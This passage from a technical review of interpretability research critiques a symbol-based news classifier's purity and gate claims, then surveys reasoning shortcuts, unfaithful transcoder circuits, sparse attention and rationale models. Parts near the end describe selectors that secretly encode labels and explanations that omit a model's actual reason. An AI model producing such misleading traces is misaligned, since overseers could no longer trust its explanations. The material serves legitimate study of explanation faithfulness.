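Even meaningless symbols would pass this test. If we gave each of the 18,000 training articles a random symbol and used it in both layers, each symbol would have about 70 articles. By chance, one label would be slightly more common than the others among each symbol's articles, and about 31 per cent of all articles would have their symbol's most common label. If we kept only those articles, every symbol would be perfectly pure. A purity score from the filtered articles would therefore be circular, and Liu does not specify which articles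 the purity comparison used.

It is also unclear which articles were used to train the network in phase 2. Liu writes in one place that it trained only on the filtered articles and in another that they supplemented the full training set. In the first case, the training data would no longer include the articles that made the network's symbols ambiguous. The network could still produce the same symbols for similar articles after training, and a purity score computed on the filtered set would not show this.

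### Accuracy, purity and gates

Liu took 18,000 articles for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing from AG News, a public collection of news articles. The four categories were equally common, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Liu reports an accuracy of 50.94 per cent after phase 1 and 47.32 per cent after phase 2.

These are low scores for this dataset. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun reported in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) that a simple classifier based on word counts reached about 89 per cent. The results are not directly comparable, because that classifier had 120,000 training articles and was not limited to 100 characters of each, but they show that scores well above 50 per cent are possible. Liu concludes that the network became more interpretable while maintaining high accuracy. However, a network that scores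 so far below a word-count classifier cannot show whether interpretable symbols reduce accuracy, because its other limitations may already reduce it by more than the symbols would.

Liu's description of the accuracy charts implies that the scores come from the 2,000 test articles, but the description and the printed scores can't both be right. With 2,000 articles, every score must be a multiple of 0.05 percentage points, and neither 50.94 nor 47.32 is. The scores also don't fit the 150 articles that Liu used to choose between versions of the network. If they come from the training articles, accuracy on new articles could be even lower.

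Liu's main claim is that the symbols after phase 2 were significantly purer than those of the baseline, but the paper has the placeholders "Expert Model Mean" and "Baseline Model Mean" instead of the two scores. The comparison of gate values for correct and incorrect predictions likewise has the word "value" in place of both results. Liu gives a p-value and names a statistical test for each comparison, yet describes the study in the methods section as exploratory and writes that "formal hypothesis testing was not conducted". The table cited for purity statistics instead contains a verbal comparison with other kinds of model.

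The baseline is unclear. In one section, it is a standard transformer without a codebook or gates, which has no symbols and therefore no symbol purity to compare. In another, it is the network that Liu went on to fine-tune. That network has symbols, but comparing it with the phase 2 network cannot separate the effect of the new losses from that of the filter or the additional training.

Liu does report that the gate values, which were concentrated near 1 after phase 1, were spread much more evenly after phase 2. Liu calls this a move from "blind optimism" to reasonable confidence and considers it the study's most significant finding. "Blind optimism" is a fair description, since a gate near 1 would be a poor estimate of a 51 per cent chance of being correct. But an even spread does not show that the gates improved, because random numbers between 0 and 1 would also be evenly spread. To test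 the claim, Liu would have to group the articles by gate value and compare each group's accuracy with its gate value. An even spread also does not match the ideal Liu describes elsewhere in the paper, which has two separate peaks, one high and one low, and treats values around 0.5 as a sign of hesitation.

### What symbol 227 reveals about the label

The paper doesn't summarize purity, but its example traces give enough detail to calculate the purity of one symbol. For the headline "Iraq War Escalates with New Attacks", Liu's software prints how many times symbol 227 occurred with each of its three most common labels. The symbol occurred 598 times in total, so the remaining 67 occurrences must be labeled World.

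| Label | Occurrences with symbol 227 | Share | Meets the filter's label condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 209 | 34.9% | yes |
| Business | 179 | 29.9% | no |
| Sci/Tech | 143 | 23.9% | no |
| World | 67 | 11.2% | no |

The uncertainty about the label, given this symbol, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the four shares:

0.53 + 0.52 + 0.49 + 0.35 ≈ 1.90 bits

Four equally common labels carry 2 bits of uncertainty, so learning that an article produced symbol 227 removes only 0.10 bits. A reader who guessed Sports every time would be wrong for almost two thirds of these articles. Liu does not state whether the record comes from before or after phase 2. If it comes from before, it is not evidence against the purity loss, but it would still be a poor example of a readable symbol.

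The software still reports World, the label that occurs least often with this symbol. It copied this label from the most similar article it found in its records (similarity 0.60), which was about world leaders supporting an Iraqi election. Liu describes the search as part of the model's decision process, but the classifier's architecture has no component that looks up old articles. Even a perfect record of how the network handled the election article would not explain how it would classify the headline about the war.

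The stored article would also fail the filter that Liu designed to find clear examples. Its first gate value is 0.405, below the required 0.5, and World is not the most common label for symbol 227. The software still marks the symbol pathway as active because the average gate value, 0.645, is above 0.5. Liu's formal definition uses a threshold of 0.7, so the pathway would count as inactive under it.

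Liu anticipates the objection that symbol 227 mostly occurs with other labels. On this view, a symbol is like a word with several senses, and only the whole chain has a definite meaning. To read the trace correctly, one would look up how the chain 227 → 227 performed in the past. According to the software, the chain occurred 596 times, and the network's prediction was correct in 49.33 per cent of those cases.

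These figures do not support the reply. Symbol 227 occurred 598 times and the chain 596 times, so the two occur in almost the same articles. Removing any two articles from the table leaves the uncertainty at about 1.9 bits. Chains could be more informative than their symbols in a network where, say, 227 → 12 usually meant World and 227 → 40 usually meant Sports. Here the second symbol adds almost no information, because it nearly always repeats the first.

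The success rate of 49.33 per cent gives no reason to expect World instead of Sports either, because it counts correct predictions of any label. It lies between the network's overall accuracies for the two phases, which suggests that a prediction with this chain is about as reliable as any other. Predictions with the chain were wrong slightly more than half the time, although Liu calls it a "historically validated reasoning pattern".

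In fact, the success rate is evidence that the chain did not determine the label. If it had, the network would have given all 596 articles the same label. The best choice would have been Sports, and at most 209 predictions, or 35 per cent, would have been correct. A success rate of 49.33 per cent means that 294 were correct, so at least 85 articles with this chain correctly received a label other than Sports. The network must have used other information to distinguish them. (This assumes that the software counts true labels, which are the ones the record stores. If it counts predicted labels, the table shows directly that the network gave articles with this symbol all four labels.)

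The gate values are the only other part of the trace that could account for the difference. They don't help a reader tell Liu's World example from the Sports one, because the two traces are identical when rounded to two decimal places. The missing information much more likely comes from the original state.

### Later work and missing controls

Liu's later work does not fill these gaps. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) applied an eight-symbol codebook to a frozen video model and found that videos of five different actions all had the same most common symbol. In this paper, Liu is more careful about what symbols mean and acknowledges that the reported p-values treat the 1,568 patches of each video as independent observations when they are not. The paper does not cite the news classifier.

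An interchange intervention on the symbols would be the most direct test of the classifier. It would have to swap the symbol in both the attention mask and the gated pathway, while leaving the original state unchanged. For symbol 227, it is hard to say which label the swap should produce, because its most common label accounts for only 35 per cent of its occurrences. Purer symbols would make the test much more informative.

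Ablation would measure how much the network depends on its symbols. Setting every gate to zero and holding the mask at its average would stop the symbols from affecting the label. If accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, the trace would be a by-product of the computation. The reverse test would remove the original state and pass on only the symbol's vector. The size of the drop in accuracy would show how much of the decision had bypassed the trace, but one would have to retrain the later parts of the network to rule out unfamiliar inputs as the cause.

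Purity needs to be tested on articles that were not used in training or filtering. The 2,000 test articles are too few to measure it with the purity loss itself, because even random symbols would score about 1.7 bits on them instead of 2. A better method is to record each symbol's most common label on the training articles, then count how often this fixed list gives the right label for a test article.

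Repeating the count for a network with a random, untrained codebook would show how much of the purity comes from learning the symbols. Nearby states often belong to similar articles, so even random codebook vectors may partly separate the articles by label.

Phase 2 introduces the purity and focus losses at the same time as the filter, drops the codebook terms and gives the network more training, so comparing it with phase 1 cannot show whether the losses have any effect. A fair test would compare phase 1, continued for the same number of steps, with versions that add the filter alone, the filter with each loss separately, and the filter with both. Each version would need several runs. Liu fixed the random seed at 42, which makes a run easier to repeat but does not show how much the results vary between runs. The 150 articles Liu used to choose between versions are also too few, because an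 accuracy near 50 per cent on 150 articles has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, more than the difference between the two phases.

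## Proofs and toy models with known answers

Nobody can say what symbol 227 should have meant, so even a well-controlled experiment on Liu's classifier would leave part of the question open. Artificial tasks avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the correct symbols in advance. They are also simple enough that researchers can prove what training on output labels can and cannot determine.

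Suppose a network sees two images of handwritten digits and has to report whether their sum is even or odd. It assigns each image a symbol from 0 to 9, treating both images in the same way, and a fixed rule then adds the symbols and outputs the parity of the total. The label depends only on the symbols, so this network has no bypass like the one in Liu's network. For images of a 3 and a 5, the intended trace is "3, 5, even", but a network that reads every digit g as 9 − g would produce "6, 4, even". Subtracting a digit from 9 flips its parity, and the two flips cancel out in the sum, so the network gets every label right even though it misreads every digit.

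### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that produces correct outputs but whose intermediate symbols have the wrong meanings. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) review the theory of these shortcuts for neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network turns the input into symbols and a logical rule derives the label from them. Researchers usually train such models on labels alone, because annotating the concepts in every input is expensive.

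Write g for the true concepts in an input (here, the two digits) and β for the rule. If the network always treats the same concepts in the same way, we can summarize it as a map α from true concepts to symbols. It fits the training labels perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The intended map leaves every concept unchanged. Any other map that satisfies the equation is a shortcut. More examples of the same combinations do not help, because the shortcut also gives the correct labels for those. With an unrestricted network, the labels cannot determine the symbols when two different combinations of concepts lead to the same label, even with unlimited, error-free data.

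One of the paper's examples is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops for them, but its trace lists a red light as the reason. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, because it would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

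In the parity task, we can count the solutions by pairing each digit with a 0. The sum is even exactly when the digit is even, so even digits must get symbols with the same parity as the symbol for 0, and odd digits must get symbols with the opposite parity. Either even digits get even symbols and odd digits get odd ones, or the reverse. Either way, each of the ten digits can have any of five symbols. Of the 10¹⁰ possible maps, 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 therefore give perfect labels, and only one of those is the intended map.

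Many of these maps give several digits the same symbol. At the extreme, the network uses symbol 0 for all even digits and symbol 1 for all odd ones. If we require a different symbol for each digit, 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 maps remain, and 16,336 of them get every digit wrong.

The count would be far higher if the network could use both images to choose each symbol, as a transformer can. It could then map each of the 50 pairs with an even sum to any of those 50 pairs, and do the same for the 50 pairs with an odd sum, giving 50¹⁰⁰ solutions, or about 10¹⁷⁰.

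These counts are not probabilities, because training does not pick a map at random. Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts can occur but need not. They cite nine papers in which models trained in the standard way learned shortcuts, mostly on benchmarks, and consider it hard to gauge how often this happens in real applications.

### Correct outputs and correct symbols

In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, Bembenek and Murray (2024) distinguish output correctness from symbol correctness. A network is output correct on an input if its final answer is right, and symbol correct if its intermediate symbols match the true ones. If the symbolic rule is right, symbol correctness guarantees output correctness, but a network can be output correct without being symbol correct. In their example, a network that adds two handwritten digits reads a 3 and a 5 as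 a pair of 4s and still gets 8.

They also argue that, for some rules, nobody can be certain from the outputs alone that a network is symbol correct, whatever its architecture, training data, training algorithm or accuracy. The result assumes no other information about the true symbols, so it does not cover networks pretrained to recognize digits. Their proof uses a two-bit version of the parity task, where a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gives the right answer. They call this an extreme case and expect correct outputs to be better evidence of symbol correctness under many other rules.

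Symbol correctness affects what a formal proof about a network covers. Bembenek and Murray point out that it is easy to prove that the sum of two nonnegative digits is at least as large as either digit. The proof extends to the handwritten digits in the images only if the network is symbol-correct; otherwise, it covers only the digits that the network assigned to them.

A shortcut doesn't make a trace unfaithful. In the parity network, the trace "6, 4, even" accurately records how the network reached its answer, since the rule did add 6 and 4. But the trace fails as an explanation because the images show a 3 and a 5.

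An interchange intervention would not reveal the problem either. Suppose we replace the symbol for the 3 with the symbol the network computed for an image of a 2, which is 7. If the symbols stood for the true digits, the label should become the parity of 2 + 5, which is odd. The network adds 7 and 4 and also outputs odd. All 19,531,250 maps pass every such test because they all give the right label for every pair of digits. Exposing a shortcut requires comparing the symbols with the images or changing the rule. If the rule output the sum instead of its parity, the network would answer 10 instead of 8 for the 3 and the 5.

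### Remedies

Training can add requirements that exclude some of the wrong maps. The table shows how many maps with perfect labels remain in the parity task under each requirement, assuming that every pair of digits occurs in training and the network meets the requirement exactly.

| Added requirement | Remaining maps |
|---|---|
| None | 19,531,250 |
| The correct symbol for images of one digit | 1,953,125 |
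| A different symbol for each digit | 28,800 |
| Both of the above | 2,880 |
| The sum as a second label | 1 |
| Whether the first digit is larger, as a second label | 1 |
| The correct symbol for images of all ten digits | 1 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. Labelling images of a single digit determines whether even digits get even symbols and fixes that digit's symbol, but each of the other nine digits can still have any of five symbols. In general, a flexible network may need labels for every combination of concepts, because it can fit the labelled combinations and misread the others. Reading each image separately avoids this, since what the network learns about a 3 then applies to every pair that contains one. Marconato and colleagues also describe a method that needs only a few labelled examples of each concept, which it compares with each input. It excludes as many shortcuts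 as full annotation does, provided the network's states for different concepts form separate clusters.

A second task helps if it distinguishes concepts that the first one confuses. For example, two images of a 3 have a sum of 6, and because both images get the same symbol, that symbol must be 3. The comparison label has only two values, like the parity label, but it also fixes all ten symbols because only one map from ten digits to ten symbols preserves their order. Which confusions would change a label therefore matters more than how much information the label contains.

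Both results depend on the pairs in the training data. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network can fit both sums by reading 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4. Adding the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 removes every shortcut, since the first fixes the 5 and the other digits follow from it. Labelling the two original pairs with their products would leave three shortcuts, because swapping 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both changes neither the sums nor the products. The paper's statement that only the intended map would remain is therefore not quite right.

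Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the input from its symbols. It cannot do this well if two digits share a symbol, so a low reconstruction loss requires a different symbol for each digit. The network that subtracts every digit from 9 easily meets this requirement, as do the other 28,799 one-to-one maps. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to complicated scenes, such as a pedestrian on a street, because the network would have to redraw them.

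Entropy terms reward the network for using all its symbols about equally often. If all digits are equally common and the network gives each digit one fixed symbol, the best score requires a different symbol for each digit. But a network can reach the same score by choosing at random among the five even symbols for every even digit and among the five odd symbols for every odd one. It would then predict every label correctly, even though its symbols carried no information about a digit except its parity. Marconato and colleagues report no formal result showing that entropy terms reduce the number of shortcuts.

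The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from simple tasks. Concept labels prevented all shortcuts on variants of digit addition and on two benchmarks with simple shapes and objects, but not on the driving dataset BDD-OIA. Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA, and none prevented every shortcut.

Without concept labels, one can still look for signs of a shortcut by training several networks and comparing their symbols. If two networks predict every label correctly but disagree about the symbols, the labels did not determine what the symbols mean. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since the same training bias could lead all the networks to the same shortcut. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 networks to disagree wherever the labels allow it, then averages their predictions. In the driving example, the average would be uncertain about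 pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights, so a reader could see which parts of a trace to distrust.

### When the network also learns the rule

So far the rule has been fixed, but a network like Liu's must also learn how its symbols lead to a label. In the parity task, any map is then acceptable as long as no symbol stands for both an even and an odd digit. About 834 million maps meet this condition, including all 3,628,800 one-to-one maps, which are harmless here because a reader could rename the symbols. Most of the others merge digits, and renaming cannot recover the lost distinctions.

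The learned rule can also be wrong. Marconato and colleagues describe a network for the parity task that reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracts the second symbol from the first. This gives the right answer for two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one. If the training data contain only these cases, the network gets every training label right but answers −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. (The paper's running text describes different training data, in which the second digit is always odd, and this rule would already fail on those data.) Concept labels are less effective here, because a network can learn accurate concepts and still combine them with the wrong rule.

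### Label purity in the parity task

Liu's purity loss addresses none of this, and in the parity task it penalizes the correct symbols. Suppose all digits are equally likely and the network correctly gives the first image the symbol 3. The second digit is even half the time, so the sum is too, and the symbol leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the label. The loss is as high as if every image had the same symbol.

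No symbol that depends on only one of the images can do better. A network that combines the images before choosing its symbols can reduce the loss to zero, but only with symbols that already encode the parity of the sum. The loss penalizes correct symbols in the same way whenever the answer depends on concepts that are informative only in combination. Unequal digit frequencies reduce the penalty only slightly. If 60 per cent of digits are even, a correct symbol still leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

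Liu could avoid the penalty by scoring the two symbols as a pair, since the pair determines the label. But the loss would then be zero for all 19,531,250 maps, so it would not distinguish the intended map from the others.

### Sparse features that hide a step

Toy models with known answers have also exposed failures of sparsity penalties. The simplest concerns sparse autoencoders, for which *what is the functional role of sae errors* gives the usual formula:

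a = Σᵢ xᵢdᵢ + ε

Here a is the activation vector, dᵢ is a feature's direction, xᵢ is how active the feature is, and ε is the part that the features fail to reconstruct. Suppose the network represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. A cat is then (1, 0) and a dog is (1, 1). A dictionary with the network's own two directions needs two active features for a dog. If the autoencoder replaces (0, 1) with (1, 1), one feature is enough, and ε is still zero for both animals. With directions scaled to length 1, the L1 penalty for a dog also falls from 2 to 1.41, while the penalty for a cat stays at 1.

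This is called feature absorption. The dog feature has absorbed the animal feature, which no longer responds to dogs. A reader would conclude that the network does not treat dogs as animals, although every dog's activation contains the animal direction. The reconstruction is perfect, so the error term does not reveal the mistake. The calculation shows why a sparsity penalty can reward absorption, but the frequency of absorption in real networks depends on how often one feature implies another and on what else the autoencoder has to represent.

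A transcoder reads the input of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and predicts the MLP's output using a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations. Because a transcoder is meant to reproduce the MLP's computation, it can make a more serious error by predicting the output accurately but computing it differently.

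*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) tests transcoders on a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. The layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for each number, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A transcoder trained on random sparse lists learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data copies of one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature for this list, although the original layer does not treat it specially.

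The sparsity penalty favors memorization because the faithful solution needs three active features for the repeated list, while the memorized solution needs only one. For example, a single feature could add up the first three numbers, subtract 2 and write the result to all three places. This would be correct for (1, 1, 1), but for (0.9, 1, 1) it would give (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the original layer returns (0.9, 1, 1). Olah found that such features depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

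Olah proposes penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. In the original layer, changing the first number affects only the first output, but in the transcoder, the memorized feature makes that change affect all three outputs. The penalty removed the memorized feature in the toy model, though it left some of the other features slightly distorted. Olah does not recommend an exact match for real networks, because superposition probably blurs their Jacobians. He also asks readers to treat the note as preliminary.

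### Two steps rewritten as one

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the original computation because each of its features reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. Anthropic proposed this design because similar features often appear in several successive layers, and representing them once makes circuits smaller. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), listed by the machine learning conference ICML, shows that writing to later layers also lets a transcoder skip steps of the original computation.

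The researchers describe the experiment in a post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons: ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1) and the same pair for c and d. If a is 1 and b is −1, the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0. If a and b are equal, both give 0. The second layer adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The network therefore needs two steps, and removing the connection between the layers breaks it.

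The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and wrote the final answer directly, and the other four each detected a case in which one XOR was false. The transcoder had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. Transcoders trained separately for each layer, whose features cannot write to later layers, were just as accurate but used second-layer features that read the four intermediate values.

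Skipping the second step can reduce the sparsity penalty. If the penalty counts active features, a first-layer feature that is already active can write to later layers without increasing the penalty, whereas a new second-layer feature would add to the count. Some penalties also depend on the length of the vectors that a feature writes. This should discourage skipping, but only weakly, because these penalties join all of a feature's vectors into a single vector before measuring its length. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers therefore has a penalty of √N, whereas N separate features would have a total penalty of N. For two layers the penalties are 1.41 and 2, and for nine layers they are 3 and 9.

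The toy result is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the failure itself. On average, 1.25 of the original network's five neurons are active per input, while the transcoder analysed in detail used about two features. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the transcoder reproduced rescaled activations, but they suggest that a faithful solution might have been at least as sparse as the transcoder's. The researchers propose adding up the lengths for each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is proportional to N. They had not tested this, and a commenter on the post who tried it on the language model Qwen 3 saw little difference in how features were distributed over the layers.

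Another commenter asked for inputs other than +1 and −1, where the lookup table and the original network might give different answers. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input but compute it differently, just as there are several ways to multiply. This difference may not matter for predicting a network's behaviour, but it does matter for checking whether the network carried out an intermediate step.

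Trained language models have no known circuit to compare with, so the researchers could test only for signs of the same failure. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version used similar numbers throughout. This pattern would occur if early features were replacing later steps, but also if the cross-layer version were correctly merging repeated features, as its designers intended.

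In a second comparison, on Gemma 2 2B, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders led to conflicting explanations of how the model continues the text of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Some per-layer features detected lists of present-tense verbs. They responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer circuit, which looked like pure memorization.

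The suppression test is good evidence that the model uses information about verb forms at that point, but it does not show that the rest of the per-layer circuit is right. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table for the licence, in which case the steps in between would be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. They also took the two Gemma transcoders from different developers, so differences in training could explain some of the disagreement.

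## Intervention tests on attention, selected text and named concepts

The correct circuit in a trained network is rarely known, so researchers usually test a trace by changing part of the network or its input and seeing how the output changes. They have done this for networks that compute their output from a few attended positions, a few selected words or a layer of named concepts.

### Sparse attention

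A text classifier's attention weights could serve as a trace, because each weight belongs to one position in the text. If sparsemax sets most of them to zero, a reader has only a few words to check. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these are the words that matter. They may not be, because an encoder mixes information between positions before the classifier computes its attention weights, so the state at a word's position may contain little about that word.

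Suppose a text has three words and all the attention weight is on the third state. If the first word accounts for 40 per cent of that state and the other two for 30 per cent each, the attention is as sparse as possible, but all three words influence the decision almost equally.

Meister and colleagues trained two small encoders, a BiLSTM (which reads a text in both directions) and a two-layer transformer, to label film reviews from IMDb and SST as positive or negative and to sort newsgroup posts into two topics. They measured each word's importance by the gradient of the output with respect to the word's vector, and also by how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. They measured how widely influence was spread by dividing its entropy by the maximum possible, so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have the same amount. The three-word example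 scores 0.99.

Sparse attention hardly changed how much the encoders mixed words. On IMDb, the spread of influence over a BiLSTM state was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In the other five combinations of encoder and task, the spread was lower with sparsemax, by at most 0.10. The next table gives the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance, for the encoder's states and for the words.

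| Encoder and task | States, softmax | States, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| BiLSTM, newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

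Sparse attention is a good guide to which states matter but a poor guide to which words matter. The result for states follows partly from the design, since a state with zero weight cannot contribute to the output. Measured with gradients, the correlation for words fell in four of the six cases. When Meister and colleagues removed words instead, it rose in three cases and fell in three, never exceeding 0.35.

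They also varied sparsity with a parameter λ and concluded that more sparsity spreads importance over more words, but the correlations they report have the opposite sign. For the BiLSTM on IMDb, λ and the entropy of word importance have a correlation of −0.935. A larger λ means sparser attention, so importance should have become more concentrated as sparsity increased. Whichever is right, the entropy was high at every setting.

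The study was also limited because its networks were small and neither importance measure is a ground truth. For example, removing one of two words that carry the same information may change nothing. Meister and colleagues also mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparse attention made their own measure of explanation more useful. Meister and colleagues therefore concluded only that they had found no evidence that sparse attention makes a network more interpretable.

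Making attention sparse in every layer of a language model restricts the mixing itself, because attention is the only way information moves between positions in a transformer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this with two models that others had already trained, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B. They gave every link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. The gate is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid and q and k are the vectors that attention already uses to compare the tokens. Fine-tuning then solves

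minimize Σ σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), subject to L_text ≤ τ

The sum over all links and layers is the expected number of open gates. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and τ is a limit close to the original model's loss. Training automatically puts more weight on closing gates when L_text is below τ and less when it is above.

The fine-tuned GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its attention links and OLMo used 0.44 per cent. Each head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) can link a token to itself or to an earlier one, which gives 2,080 possible links in a 64-token text. At 0.22 per cent, about five of those are used. The models became slightly worse at predicting text. Draye and colleagues set τ at 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25.

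They then measured how many attention heads a circuit needs. They ranked the heads by how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed when they replaced a head's activations with those from an altered prompt. They kept the top-ranked heads, froze the rest, and looked for the smallest set that preserved 90 per cent of the preference. To continue a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. On a range of tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

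This tests sufficiency, and the heads passed by construction because the search stopped only when the set was sufficient. The new result is the size of the set. For each model, Draye and colleagues report the smaller of the two circuits found by freezing at zero and freezing at the average.

They also used cross-layer transcoders to trace connections between features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original model. This evidence is weaker, because a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps of the computation it is meant to reproduce.

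Draye and colleagues did not repeat the word-importance test, so their results do not overturn the earlier finding, but they do make the objection easier to check. A closed gate passes no information, so a reader can list every route by which a word could have reached the answer. However, these are the fine-tuned model's routes, and the original model may have used others. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. Draye and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would have simpler circuits.

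### Rationales and the words a model may read

One can also hide most of the text from the part of the network that decides. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the model in two. A selector reads the whole text and picks some words, which they call the rationale, and a predictor sees only those words. Let zₜ be 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 otherwise. For a text x with rating y, the two parts learn together to minimize

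‖pred(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error, the second penalizes each selected word, and the third penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words. Picking words 4, 5 and 6 of a long review adds 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while picking words 4, 9 and 15 adds 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, so the third term favours phrases over scattered words. The selector is trained without labels showing which words are good reasons.

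Lei and colleagues trained the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. People had marked which sentences in 994 reviews discuss each aspect. When the model predicted the appearance rating, it selected 14 per cent of the words, and 96.3 per cent of those were in sentences marked as being about appearance. An attention model that selected about as many words scored 80.6 per cent. For palate, the model scored 80.2 per cent and the attention model 65.3 per cent. These scores measure plausibility because they compare the selected words with what people judged relevant.

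Unselected words can affect the answer even though the predictor never receives them, because the selector processes the full text and its choice of words may encode information about the rest. This weakens the argument for faithfulness, which relies on the design keeping unselected words from the predictor.

For example, the review "Lovely colour but it smells of wet cardboard" might have a negative rating for smell, and a good rationale would be "smells of wet cardboard". But the selector could instead work out the rating itself and encode it by picking the first word of the review for negative and the last word for positive. Here it would pick "Lovely", and a predictor that had learned the code would correctly predict a negative rating. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.01, the good rationale has a penalty of 0.05 and the code has a penalty of 0.02. Both give zero prediction error, so training favours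 the code.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves a general version of this. If the label has no noise and there are at least as many input features as labels, selecting a single feature is enough to encode the label. If the penalty also grows with the number of selected features, the objective favors this single-feature code. Sparsity therefore favors the failure, much as it favored memorization of a repeated list in a transcoder.

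The continuity term does not prevent signalling either. A block of 20 consecutive words can start at 126 positions in a 145-word review, the average length in the beer data. The choice of starting position can carry almost 7 bits, and a positive or negative label needs only one.

Trained models sometimes select text that explains nothing. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) includes a review that calls a beer cloudy and "pretty gross". One selector chose a full stop, the word "looks" and the word "no" twice. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), Liu (not the Liu of the news classifier), Niu and colleagues show a positive review from which the selector picked only a full stop. They describe the example as cherry-picked, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often.

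Their main experiment examined how such a code could start. They trained a selector to pick a random 10 per cent of each beer review, without rewarding it for choosing useful words, and then trained a predictor on these fragments. This predictor reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little evidence about the rating.

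The random selector's choices did not depend on the labels, so this was not yet signalling. The predictor had learned accidental patterns in the training data, and Liu and colleagues report that it did poorly on validation reviews. In ordinary training, though, the selector is trained to reduce the predictor's loss. If the predictor happens to associate full stops with positive reviews, the selector can lower the loss by picking full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the association.

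A selected full stop would at least alert the reader, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more deceptive case in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). In their invented film review, the word "Iran" leads the selector to the negative class, but it selects the word "disappointed". The predictor uses "disappointed" and a reader would find it convincing, but the trace omits "Iran", the actual reason for the decision.

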